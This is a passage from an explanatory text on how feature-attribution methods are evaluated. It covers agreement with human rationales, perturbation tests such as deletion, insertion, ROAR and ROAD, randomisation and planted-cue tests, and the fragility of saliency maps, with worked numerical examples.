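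It isn't always clear whether the rationales in a dataset are complete. DeYoung and colleagues treat the rationales in FEVER as more or less complete, but Carton, Rathore and Tan don't expect them to cover all the relevant information (*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, 2020).

The wording of the instructions can also affect which words people mark. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked people judging sentiment to mark every word that showed evidence for their label. For CoS-E, they asked people to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence. Someone following the first instruction would mark both adjectives in "a brilliant, wonderful film", but might mark neither under the second, because either adjective alone could be enough to keep them confident.

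*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) reports that e-SNLI annotators had to focus on "non-obvious elements" and ignore words that both sentences repeat. For "A man plays a guitar on stage" and "A man plays an instrument", an annotator would mark "guitar" and "instrument" but not "man" or "plays", even though a network also has to check that those words match. When neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, so a network that compares the two sentences will lose points even if its map of word importance is faithful.

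For some labels, people have no words to highlight. Carton and colleagues use Wikipedia comments in which people highlighted personal attacks. If a comment contains no attack, its human rationale is empty, so a method that must highlight something will always be scored as wrong.

### The three ERASER scores

Token F1 compares two sets of words (a token is a word or part of one). Precision P is the share of the method's words that people marked, and recall R is the share of the people's words that the method found. F1 combines them:

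$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For example, in the review "I went in tired and came out completely won over", people mark "completely won over", and the method's top three words are "out", "completely" and "won". Two of the method's three words are among the three that people marked, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

The second score, IOU F1, compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. The two spans here share two words and cover four in total, so their intersection over union is 2/4, or 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only if the overlap is more than 0.5, so these spans don't match. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit that reuses the scores, also requires an overlap "above 50%". Software that accepts "at least 0.5" would count the match, changing the sentence's IOU F1 from 0 to 1.

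IOU F1 also depends on whether the marked words are next to each other. If people had marked three separate words and the method had picked two of them plus one wrong word, two of the three one-word spans would match. IOU F1 would be 0.67, with the method still getting two of three words right.

The third score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), uses the weights themselves. We lower a threshold from the largest weight to the smallest and calculate precision and recall at each step. A common way to compute the area is average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each word that people marked. If the method ranks "won" first, "completely" second, "out" third and "over" fourth, the precisions at the marked words are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. A random ranking of these ten words would score 0.45 on average.

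That baseline varies widely between collections. DeYoung and colleagues scored gradients, LIME and attention weights, which a network uses to decide how much information to take from each word:

| Collection | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
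| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |

An AUPRC means little without the random score for the same collection. LIME's highest score was on CoS-E, where it did worse than random. Its score on FEVER was much lower, at 0.291, but was the best result there.

Attention's high scores on the first two collections may come from the way the software draws the precision-recall curve. If a map gives every word the same weight, the curve has only one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of marked words. Some software adds a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, then joins the two with a straight line. On Evidence Inference, the area under that line would be (1 + 0.014)/2, or 0.507, almost exactly attention's score, while the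 same map's average precision would be only 0.014. On BoolQ, the area would be about 0.54, also close to attention's score. The attention weights on these very long documents may have been so small and similar that many were tied.

### How many words to count

Calculating token F1 or IOU F1 from an attribution map requires choosing how many of the top words, k, to keep. Suppose the ranking in our example continues with "came" in fifth place. The map stays the same throughout this table:

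| k | Token F1 | Overlap of the spans | Match (more than 0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | No |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | No |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 | No |

Setting k to 3, the number of words that people marked, gives a worse score than setting it to 2 or 4. These changes in score partly average out over many sentences, but a method that tends to rank correct words fourth or fifth will still score better with a larger k.

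To turn weights into a set of words, DeYoung and colleagues select the k words with the highest weights, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the collection. Short and long sentences therefore get the same k. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues instead set k for each sentence by multiplying its length by the average share of words that people marked, which was about 30% for their sentiment data.

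Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, set k, the number of top words to keep, separately for each map. They use the number of peaks, which are words with a higher weight than both neighbours and than the sentence average. They tested this on e-SNLI with six methods and DistilBERT, a small language model. Partition SHAP averaged 4.5 peaks and Integrated Gradients averaged 7.3, while people marked about 4 words.

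Counting peaks brought Integrated Gradients and gradient times input slightly closer to the other methods. Mean agreement rose by 0.01 and 0.02 compared with a fixed k of 4, but did not improve on any fixed k above 5. Part of the improvement probably comes from keeping more words, because any two methods agree more as k approaches the length of the sentence, and completely when k includes every word.

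The scale also makes agreement look higher than it is. Kamp and colleagues score each word by the share of methods that selected it, then average over all words that at least one method selected. If two methods select completely different words, every selected word gets one half, so the average is 0.50 rather than 0.

Counting peaks also works poorly for phrases. In our review, "won" has the largest weight, and the weights fall away on both sides, so "completely" and "over" are not peaks. The map has only one peak, so k is 1 and token F1 is only 0.50. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated words might not capture how people group words into phrases. Counting peaks is a reasonable fallback when nobody has marked the text, but if human rationales are available, plotting the scores over a range of k is more informative.

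### An early comparison of methods

Scores based on the full ranking avoid the choice of k. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used mean average precision (MAP), which is the average precision for each text, averaged over all texts. Human agreement was one of five properties they measured, alongside faithfulness, two kinds of consistency, and how well the explanation indicates the model's confidence. They compared gradient-based methods, LIME, sampled Shapley values and occlusion (removing one word at a time). They tested these methods on e-SNLI pairs, film reviews and tweets, using a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older network that reads words in order) and BERT, a Transformer.

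For BERT, gradient times input agreed best with human explanations, but only when each word's weight was the L2 norm of its values. Networks represent each word as a long list of numbers, and the gradient has a value for each one. To get a single weight for the word, we can average these values or take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. For values of 3 and −3, the average is 0 but the norm is 4.24. With averaging, gradient-based methods scored close to or below maps from untrained networks.

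A drawback of the norm is that it is never negative. In "a slow but lovely film", it could give a large weight to "slow", which lowers the score, but someone marking reasons for a positive label would leave that word out. Two studies of "gradient times input" may therefore be testing quite different methods if they combine the values differently.

Atanasova and colleagues explained each text's correct label, even when the model had predicted a different one. This simplifies the comparison with human rationales, because people were explaining the same label. But when the model is wrong, the map shows evidence for an answer the model didn't give.

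BERT was the most accurate model, and its word-importance scores agreed best with human explanations. On e-SNLI, however, the LSTM was more accurate than the convolutional network but its scores agreed less with human explanations. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues later found that among 16 Transformers, the explanations of larger models tended to agree less with those of people. The 2020 result may therefore depend more on how well each attribution method suits each architecture than on accuracy.

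Kamp and colleagues found that, at a fixed k, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with people better than gradient-based methods did, while Atanasova and colleagues had found the reverse. The studies differ in their models, scores and treatment of k, so neither ranking is a reliable guide for a new task.

### Recent results for language models

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared six explanation methods on film reviews and tweets. They used five encoder models, ranging from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, to classify the text. The highest human agreement they highlight is a MAP of 0.9685, for LIME on DeBERTa-xlarge.

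This is surprisingly high. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on Movie Reviews, LIME's AUPRC, a closely related score, was 0.280, barely above random. A better model might explain some of the difference, but so might the formula. Mersha and colleagues divide the sum of the precisions by n, which they define both as the number of relevant words and as the number of words retrieved. In our review, the top three words include two correct ones, in first and second place, so the precisions add up to 2. Dividing by the three words retrieved gives 0.67, while dividing by the two correct words among them gives 1.00, even though the method missed "over". The 0.9685 is hard to interpret without knowing which number they used.

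What people should mark is less clear for models that write answers. A film review has one label to justify, but a generated paragraph contains many claims, each of which may depend on different parts of the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) addresses this by selecting whole sentences from the prompt. It tests the selections for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but compares them with sentences chosen by other language models instead of by people.

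On HC3, a question-answering dataset, the method's agreement with Llama's choices was 0.72 on one score and 0.82 on another. On the first score, the other models' agreement with Llama ranged from 0.51 for GPT-4o mini to 0.85 for Gemma, so the result depends heavily on which model is the reference. *Sentence-Level Attribution* justifies using models as judges partly on the grounds that they share biases with the model being explained. But shared biases make them worse substitutes for people, since they may all pick the same sentences for reasons a reader wouldn't recognise.

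Language models have also started to write rationales. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses rationales written by a language model for SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, and CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Two people checked 195 of the SST-2 rationales and 51 of the CoLA ones. A high score on these collections therefore shows agreement with a language model's rationales, only some of which people have checked.

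### How much annotators disagree

*Learning to Explain* measures agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.84 for SST-2, 0.64 for CoLA and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech collection in which three people annotated each example. Some of this difference comes from the tasks, since words like "excellent" are easy to agree on. But the SST-2 and CoLA annotators were checking existing rationales, and two people shown the same suggestion will probably agree more than two people starting with unmarked text.

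DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator's marks with the majority vote. The average F1 was 0.80 for e-SNLI, 0.65 for CoS-E and 0.62 for BoolQ. These figures could serve as a human ceiling, but for e-SNLI and BoolQ the majority vote includes the annotator's own marks, which raises the score.

The effect is clearest on Movie Reviews, which had two annotators. Each annotator's recall against the majority was 0.99, which suggests that a word counted only if both had marked it, so an annotator could hardly miss any. Precision was 0.69, meaning that about 69% of the words one annotator marked were also marked by the other. If they marked similar amounts, their F1 with each other would be about 0.69, lower than the reported 0.80. An attribution method's choices don't count toward the majority, so comparing each annotator with the others would give a fairer ceiling.

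Averaging over more annotators reduces random disagreement, but it can hide differences between groups. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 people in six groups, split by two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Each person labelled about ten texts and marked the words behind their own choice, whereas most datasets give annotators the label and ask them to justify it. The researchers compared the marked words only on texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, to separate differences in reasoning from differences in opinion.

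The groups still differed systematically in the words they marked. The models' maps generally agreed best with older and White annotators. A model can therefore look more human-like when it is scored against a collection annotated mostly by one group than when it is scored against another group's annotations.

The size of these differences is uncertain. Each text had only one annotator from each group, so the results describe averages over many texts, not how a group reads a particular sentence. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also replaced people whose stated ethnicity didn't match their recruitment record, many of whom were recruited as Latino but identified as White. The remaining groups are probably more distinct than the populations they represent. The maps came from two methods, one based on attention and one that passes importance back through the layers, so some of the apparent bias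 could come from the methods instead of the models.

### Human rationales can leave out what the model needs

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales as if an attribution method had produced them. They deleted every word that people hadn't marked and checked whether the model kept its prediction, a test known as sufficiency. In one FEVER example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator hadn't marked the album's title, and without it the model lost nearly all its confidence in its original prediction. A person reading the whole text already knows which album it is about, so the title doesn't seem like evidence.

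In another example, people marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences about a man on a couch. Those words looked adequate, but the model's confidence again dropped when it was given only them, apparently because it hadn't learned that someone who is sitting isn't lying down.

In five of the six collections, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler. This may be because RoBERTa was trained on complete texts rather than isolated fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained it on the marked words alone, its accuracy on such fragments improved in four of the six collections, and in three of those it was more accurate than the version trained and run on full texts. The marked words therefore often contained enough information for the task, even when the original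 model could not use it without other words.

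## Testing faithfulness, and how far the tests can be relied on

Comparing a map with other maps or with human marks doesn't involve what the network computes. To check whether a stable or human-like map is faithful, researchers have to change something and see how the network or the map responds. The tests differ in what they change:

| Test | What researchers change | What a good result shows |
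|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | The input | The output depends on the marked parts, at least for the altered inputs |
| Randomisation test | The trained weights | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Planted-feature test | The training data | The method found one known piece of evidence in this network |

### Deletion and insertion curves

The best-known perturbation tests, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from an image, starting with those ranked most important by the map, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. The score for each test is the area under the probability curve. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are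 better.

Suppose the wolf classifier gives a photograph of a husky a 0.90 probability of "wolf". We divide the photograph into five equal patches: two of snow, one of the muzzle, one of the body and one of trees. One map ranks the snow first, then the muzzle, the body and the trees. The other ranks the muzzle and body first, then the snow and the trees.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
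|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Animal first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image. If we join the points with straight lines, the area for the first map is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 0.27. The area for the second is 0.51. The snow map scores better, which is the correct result, although a person would probably prefer the other map.

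The calculation uses only the order in which a map ranks the patches by importance. Two maps with the same ranking get the same score, even if one gives nearly all the importance to a single snow patch and the other spreads it almost evenly across the patches.

The score should also be compared with that of a random ranking. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for 2,000 ImageNet images. On one network, RISE scored 0.546 and a random ranking scored 0.233. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, scored 0.154, so its rankings were worse than random on this test.

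Deletion and insertion can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion begins at the real photograph and stays close to it at first, whereas insertion begins at an artificial image. Spread-out maps do well at insertion because they restore some context along with the main evidence, and sharper maps do well at deletion. The first few steps largely determine both scores, so neither is a good test of how a map ranks the less important pixels. Some studies stop the curve early, after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). Scores from these shortened curves aren't comparable with those from a full curve.

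### The correlation used in μFidelity

μFidelity uses the size of the importance numbers as well as their order. It is the fidelity score that Fel and colleagues reported alongside MeGe and ReCo. It removes random sets of pixels and correlates the total importance of each set with the drop in the output:

$$\mu F = \text{Corr}_{S:\,|S| = k}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \Phi(x)_i,\ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

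Here S is a random set of k pixels, Φ(x)ᵢ is the importance of pixel i, and x_{∖S} is the image with the pixels in S set to a baseline value. Fel and colleagues removed 15% of the image each time and used zero as the baseline.

Because every set has the same size, adding a constant to the whole map doesn't change the score. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, ignores x₄, and receives an input of four ones. The map (3, 2, 1, 0) is correct. If we set any two inputs to zero, the output drops by the sum of their importance numbers, so the correlation is 1. If we subtract 3 from every number, the map becomes (0, −1, −2, −3). The sum for every pair falls by 6, so the correlation is still 1, but according to the new map, x₁ is irrelevant and the other inputs lower the output.

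Yeh and colleagues' infidelity score would catch this error. It averages the squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts and the actual change. With the same pairs, it is 0 for the correct map and 36 for the shifted one.

Fel and colleagues note that a fidelity test may favour methods that use the same baseline internally. RISE, which had the best fidelity on ImageNet, sets pixels to zero to make its maps, as the test does. But a shared baseline doesn't guarantee a good score, because Integrated Gradients also used a zero baseline and did badly on CIFAR-10.

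### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two perturbation tests in ERASER. If R is the set of words that an explanation selects and p is the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's predicted probability drops when the selected words are deleted, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency, which Carton and colleagues used to test human rationales, measures the drop when only the selected words are kept. A small drop is good here, so a lower score is better despite the name. When the explanation gives each word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

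Suppose a model gives "a brilliant, wonderful film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects only "brilliant". Without that word the probability is still 0.93, because "wonderful" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.02, which is poor. With that word alone the probability is 0.94, so sufficiency is 0.01, which is good because lower is better. For "not bad", an explanation that selects "not" could get the opposite result. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.80 to 0.10 without "not", but is only 0.30 with "not" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.50. Comprehensiveness tests whether the selected words were necessary for the prediction, as "not" was, and sufficiency tests whether they were enough for it, as "brilliant" was. Both scores are correct, but reporting only one means choosing which kind of importance to count.

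### Removing evidence creates unfamiliar inputs

Training photographs rarely contain grey holes. When the output drops after a deletion, the cause may be the lost evidence or the hole itself. *RISE* points out that masking can also add evidence. If we restore an oval region on a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon.

RISE uses a blurred canvas for insertion because it produces fewer sharp edges than a constant colour. It keeps a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The paper's stated aim for deletion is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This is a questionable reason for choosing a fill, since a colour that disrupts the network will lower the predicted probability whether or not the pixels it covers mattered.

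In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has been trained on images with pixels replaced, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, a retrained ImageNet network still reached about 64% accuracy, against 77% on intact images, while the original network's accuracy fell close to zero. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking on this test.

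However, the retrained network isn't the network that the map explains. In the earlier example, the snow and the muzzle predict "wolf" equally well and the original network uses only the snow, so a faithful map marks the snow. If we remove the snow from every photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to use the muzzle, and its accuracy won't drop. ROAR would then give a faithful map the worst possible score, because it measures how much useful information the marked pixels hold that the rest of the image lacks. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since five levels of removal with five training runs each would require training 25 networks for every attribution method.

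The shape of the holes left by removed pixels can reveal the answer. If a method marks the outline of each bird, the network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes this shape harder to detect by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. ROAD tests the original network without retraining, which avoids ROAR's main conceptual problem and most of its computation.

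However, better infilling can restore what the test was meant to remove. If we delete a small patch in the middle of a snowfield and fill it from the surrounding pixels, we get snow again. The network's output barely changes, so the snow appears unimportant. Infilling works best when the removed evidence differs from its surroundings, as a printed letter on an X-ray does.

### Randomising the network

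A randomisation test checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. In the second, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the training images. They compared the resulting maps with those from the normal network, by eye and with measures such as Spearman correlation and SSIM.

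Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's higher layers, which decide what class an image belongs to, and checked whether each method's maps changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network, failed because its maps stayed much the same. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. The maps from both failed methods looked convincing because they traced the edges of the object, as a simple edge detector would without any training.

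Later papers argued that how researchers run the test can determine who passes:

- Multiplying by the input makes maps look alike whatever the weights are, just as it raises MeGe, and dropping the signs before the comparison can strengthen the effect.
- Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that some of the failures came from the tasks. If the only informative pixels are those of the digit, two quite different networks may both have to rely on them, and faithful maps of the two would look similar.
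- In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that randomising from the top down leaves strong signals from the lower layers largely in place (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*). A faithful map of the partly randomised network should then keep some resemblance to the original. They also showed that noisy, uninformative maps score very well, because two noisy maps have little in common.

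These objections weaken any ranking of methods by how much their maps change, but it still counts against a method if its maps stay the same when the network's behaviour has clearly changed.

If a randomised network uses different evidence from the original, a faithful method must pass the test, but an unfaithful method can pass too. Suppose a method uses a network's weights to seed a random number generator and marks whatever pixels come out. Changing a single weight gives a completely different map, so the method passes even though its maps contain no information about the evidence the network uses.

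### Planting a known cue

In a planted-feature test, researchers arrange for a network to rely on a cue they chose, and then check whether the map marks it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as a coloured square in one corner or a rare word.
2. Add it to the training data so that it predicts the label, and make the rest of the input uninformative, for example by assigning the labels at random before adding the cue.
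3. Train the network and verify that it uses the cue.
4. Compute maps for new inputs and measure how much of the importance falls on the cue.

The third step is easy to neglect. Suppose the square means "cat" and its absence means "dog". The network almost certainly uses the square and little else if it is 99% accurate on new images with the correct cue, 50% accurate when we put the square in a random half of the images, and 1% accurate when we reverse the rule. If the animals' appearance also predicted the label, high accuracy alone would not show this, because the network could be combining the two cues in unknown proportions. We should also paste in a second square unrelated to the label, because an explanation method that marks both squares may only be responding to bright shapes.

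In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), Yang and Kim pasted objects onto background scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The images are the same for both networks, so the first network's attribution maps should give the object more importance than the second's. The test doesn't require knowing exactly how important the object is to either network.

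Planted cues give the most direct evidence of faithfulness, because a map that misses the only cue a network uses is wrong. But we can know the cue without knowing exactly what a correct map looks like. If the cue is a square in one corner of the image, the network may respond only to its edges, in which case a map that leaves the middle blank is correct. And when the network answers "dog" because the square is missing, the empty corner is important even though there is nothing there to highlight.

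The results also may not carry over to ordinary networks. A planted cue is usually small, sharp and in a known place, and it works alone. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence for "dog" may include fur, ears, a lead and a lawn, several of which can substitute for one another. A method that reliably finds a red square could still divide the credit badly among these, so failing to find the square is more informative than finding it.

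### Do the tests agree?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychological testing to perturbation tests. If a test measures one underlying quality, it should rank the attribution methods in roughly the same order on different images, and other versions of the test should give similar rankings. Tomsett and colleagues found that the tests had high variance and low consistency, and that the results depended strongly on the colour used to replace pixels. The method with the best average score could therefore still do worse than others on many individual images.

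Poppi, Cornia and colleagues showed in 2021 that a useless map could get a near-perfect score on average drop, a popular measure that multiplies the image by the map and records how much confidence the network loses. Their map, Fake-CAM, gives every pixel an importance of 1 except one corner pixel, which gets 0. The multiplied image is practically the original, so the network loses almost no confidence. Deletion would have exposed Fake-CAM, because a map full of ties gives no useful order for removing pixels. Average drop resembles sufficiency, and any test that measures only whether the marked parts are enough will favour maps that mark everything, unless the test limits how much a map can mark.

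Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much the method of removal matters for breast MRI scans. They used a transformer that classifies scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one, and scored maps on 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways: with a black or white value far outside the normal range, with the darkest value in the scan, and by attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better (Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM):

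| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best method beat a random ranking by 0.176 with attention masking, but by only 0.009 with black patches. The patches probably disrupted the network so much that it made little difference which part of the scan they covered. If the network gave the same output for every damaged scan, its average confidence across the three classes would be exactly one third, and the random score of 0.355 is close to that.

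Poolpol and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the removal strategy. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods under all four strategies, and their confidence intervals always overlapped, so changes in which came first may be due to chance. The biggest difference between strategies was how clearly the test separated good methods from random ones. The order of the weaker methods is uncertain because the paper gives one of them, GMAR, an attention-masking score of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

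The study also shows that a map's score depends on whether it explains a particular class. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while plain attention maps are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention. Grad-CAM's lead over attention may therefore come largely from being class-specific. All these results come from a single network with 57% accuracy. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a map should be faithful to a weak network too, which is right, but a network's confidence also has less room to fall when it starts low.

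A much larger comparison found more agreement. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets and 17 scores for various properties. Five of the faithfulness scores ranked the methods in similar orders. They included two based on deletion curves, a version of sufficiency, and one that uses the same kind of correlation as μFidelity. Sensitivity-N, another score based on removing random sets of features, correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65.

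Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the other scores. Both hardly varied, so they gave little basis for ranking the methods, and the lack of agreement isn't strong evidence of a conflict. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and a little noise in the curve was enough to make it 0 most of the time. The version of infidelity used, which adds noise to the inputs, was nearly identical for almost every method.

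The agreement among the five tests may also be less impressive than it looks, because they all replaced the same groups of features with the same values. The attribution methods used those groups and values too. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method, but it makes its maps by replacing features and recording the change in the output, which is almost what the tests do. This could explain why it did so well here but worse than chance in the ImageNet insertion test, though the tasks are also very different.

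Saifullah and colleagues tested several candidate replacement values by replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random, then kept the candidate that hurt each model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from inputs unfamiliar to the model. But a replacement could also do less harm because it leaves some of the information in place, as blurring does.

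Even a perfect way of removing features wouldn't make all the tests agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four on-off inputs and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three maps, using the top two inputs of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

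| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map is the best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of each single change, but its top two inputs produce an output of only 1 on their own. There is no measurement error, because we know the model completely and "off" is a normal value for its inputs. The example shows that better measurement won't always remove conflicts between tests, but because it was built to produce a conflict, it can't show how often they occur in practice.

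Shanklin and colleagues conclude that asking for faithfulness is incomplete until we say what an explanation claims. "These words were enough" and "these words were necessary" are different claims and need different tests. They think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. This seems right for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but tests can also disagree when they are meant to answer the same question. Someone who blacks out patches and someone who masks them in the transformer both want to know what happens without those patches, but blacking them out is a poor way to find out.

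Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. A test that changes one factor at a time would reveal this. But if either the short history or the heavy credit use were enough to add the full 4, changing only one of them would have no effect, and the same test would wrongly indicate that neither matters.

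## Whether stable explanations are faithful

The usual argument for stability is that viewers can't trust an unstable explanation. Suppose an invisible change to an image moves the heatmap's highlight from a wolf's muzzle to the snow while the prediction stays the same. A viewer can't use either heatmap to tell what the network relied on, because another invisible change might move the highlight again. On this view, a faithful heatmap must be stable, so a low stability score counts against the explanation method.

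### Changing a map without changing the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for invisible changes to photographs that drastically altered the heatmap but kept the predicted class, and found them for several gradient-based methods. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered a photograph so that its heatmap resembled a target they had picked in advance, while the photograph looked the same and the network's output hardly changed.

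Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, trace the problem to the irregular gradients of deep networks, and partly to their curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the output changes from point to point. A network can have an almost steady output and a wildly unsteady slope. Suppose one has a single input and computes

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(1000x)$$

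The function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) is a straight line plus a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.001. Its gradient is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. The gradient is 2 at x = 0 and about 0 at x = 0.00314, although the output rises by only 0.003 between those points. A gradient map would show x as very important at the first point and irrelevant at the second.

An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels in an image, so there are many directions in which the gradient might change while the output stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much a gradient map can change, and this limit rises with the network's curvature. They also found that replacing ReLU with a smoother function made the maps harder to manipulate. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps between small linear regions, which has much the same effect as curvature.

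The method still reports the correct gradient under the attack, which is 2 at one point and 0 at the other. But most people who look at a map want to know how much the output depends on x, and the slope at a single point is a poor measure of that here. If we lower x by 0.1 from either point, the output falls by about 0.1, while the two gradients predict falls of 0.2 and 0.

The same reasoning works for any map that predicts the effect of removing something. Suppose the map for a photograph predicts that removing the muzzle would lower the probability of "wolf" by 0.40, and the map for a nearly identical copy predicts a drop of 0.05. If the actual drop is the same for both images, at least one map must be wrong by 0.175 or more, half the gap between the two predictions. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that a map much more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity for some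 nearby input.

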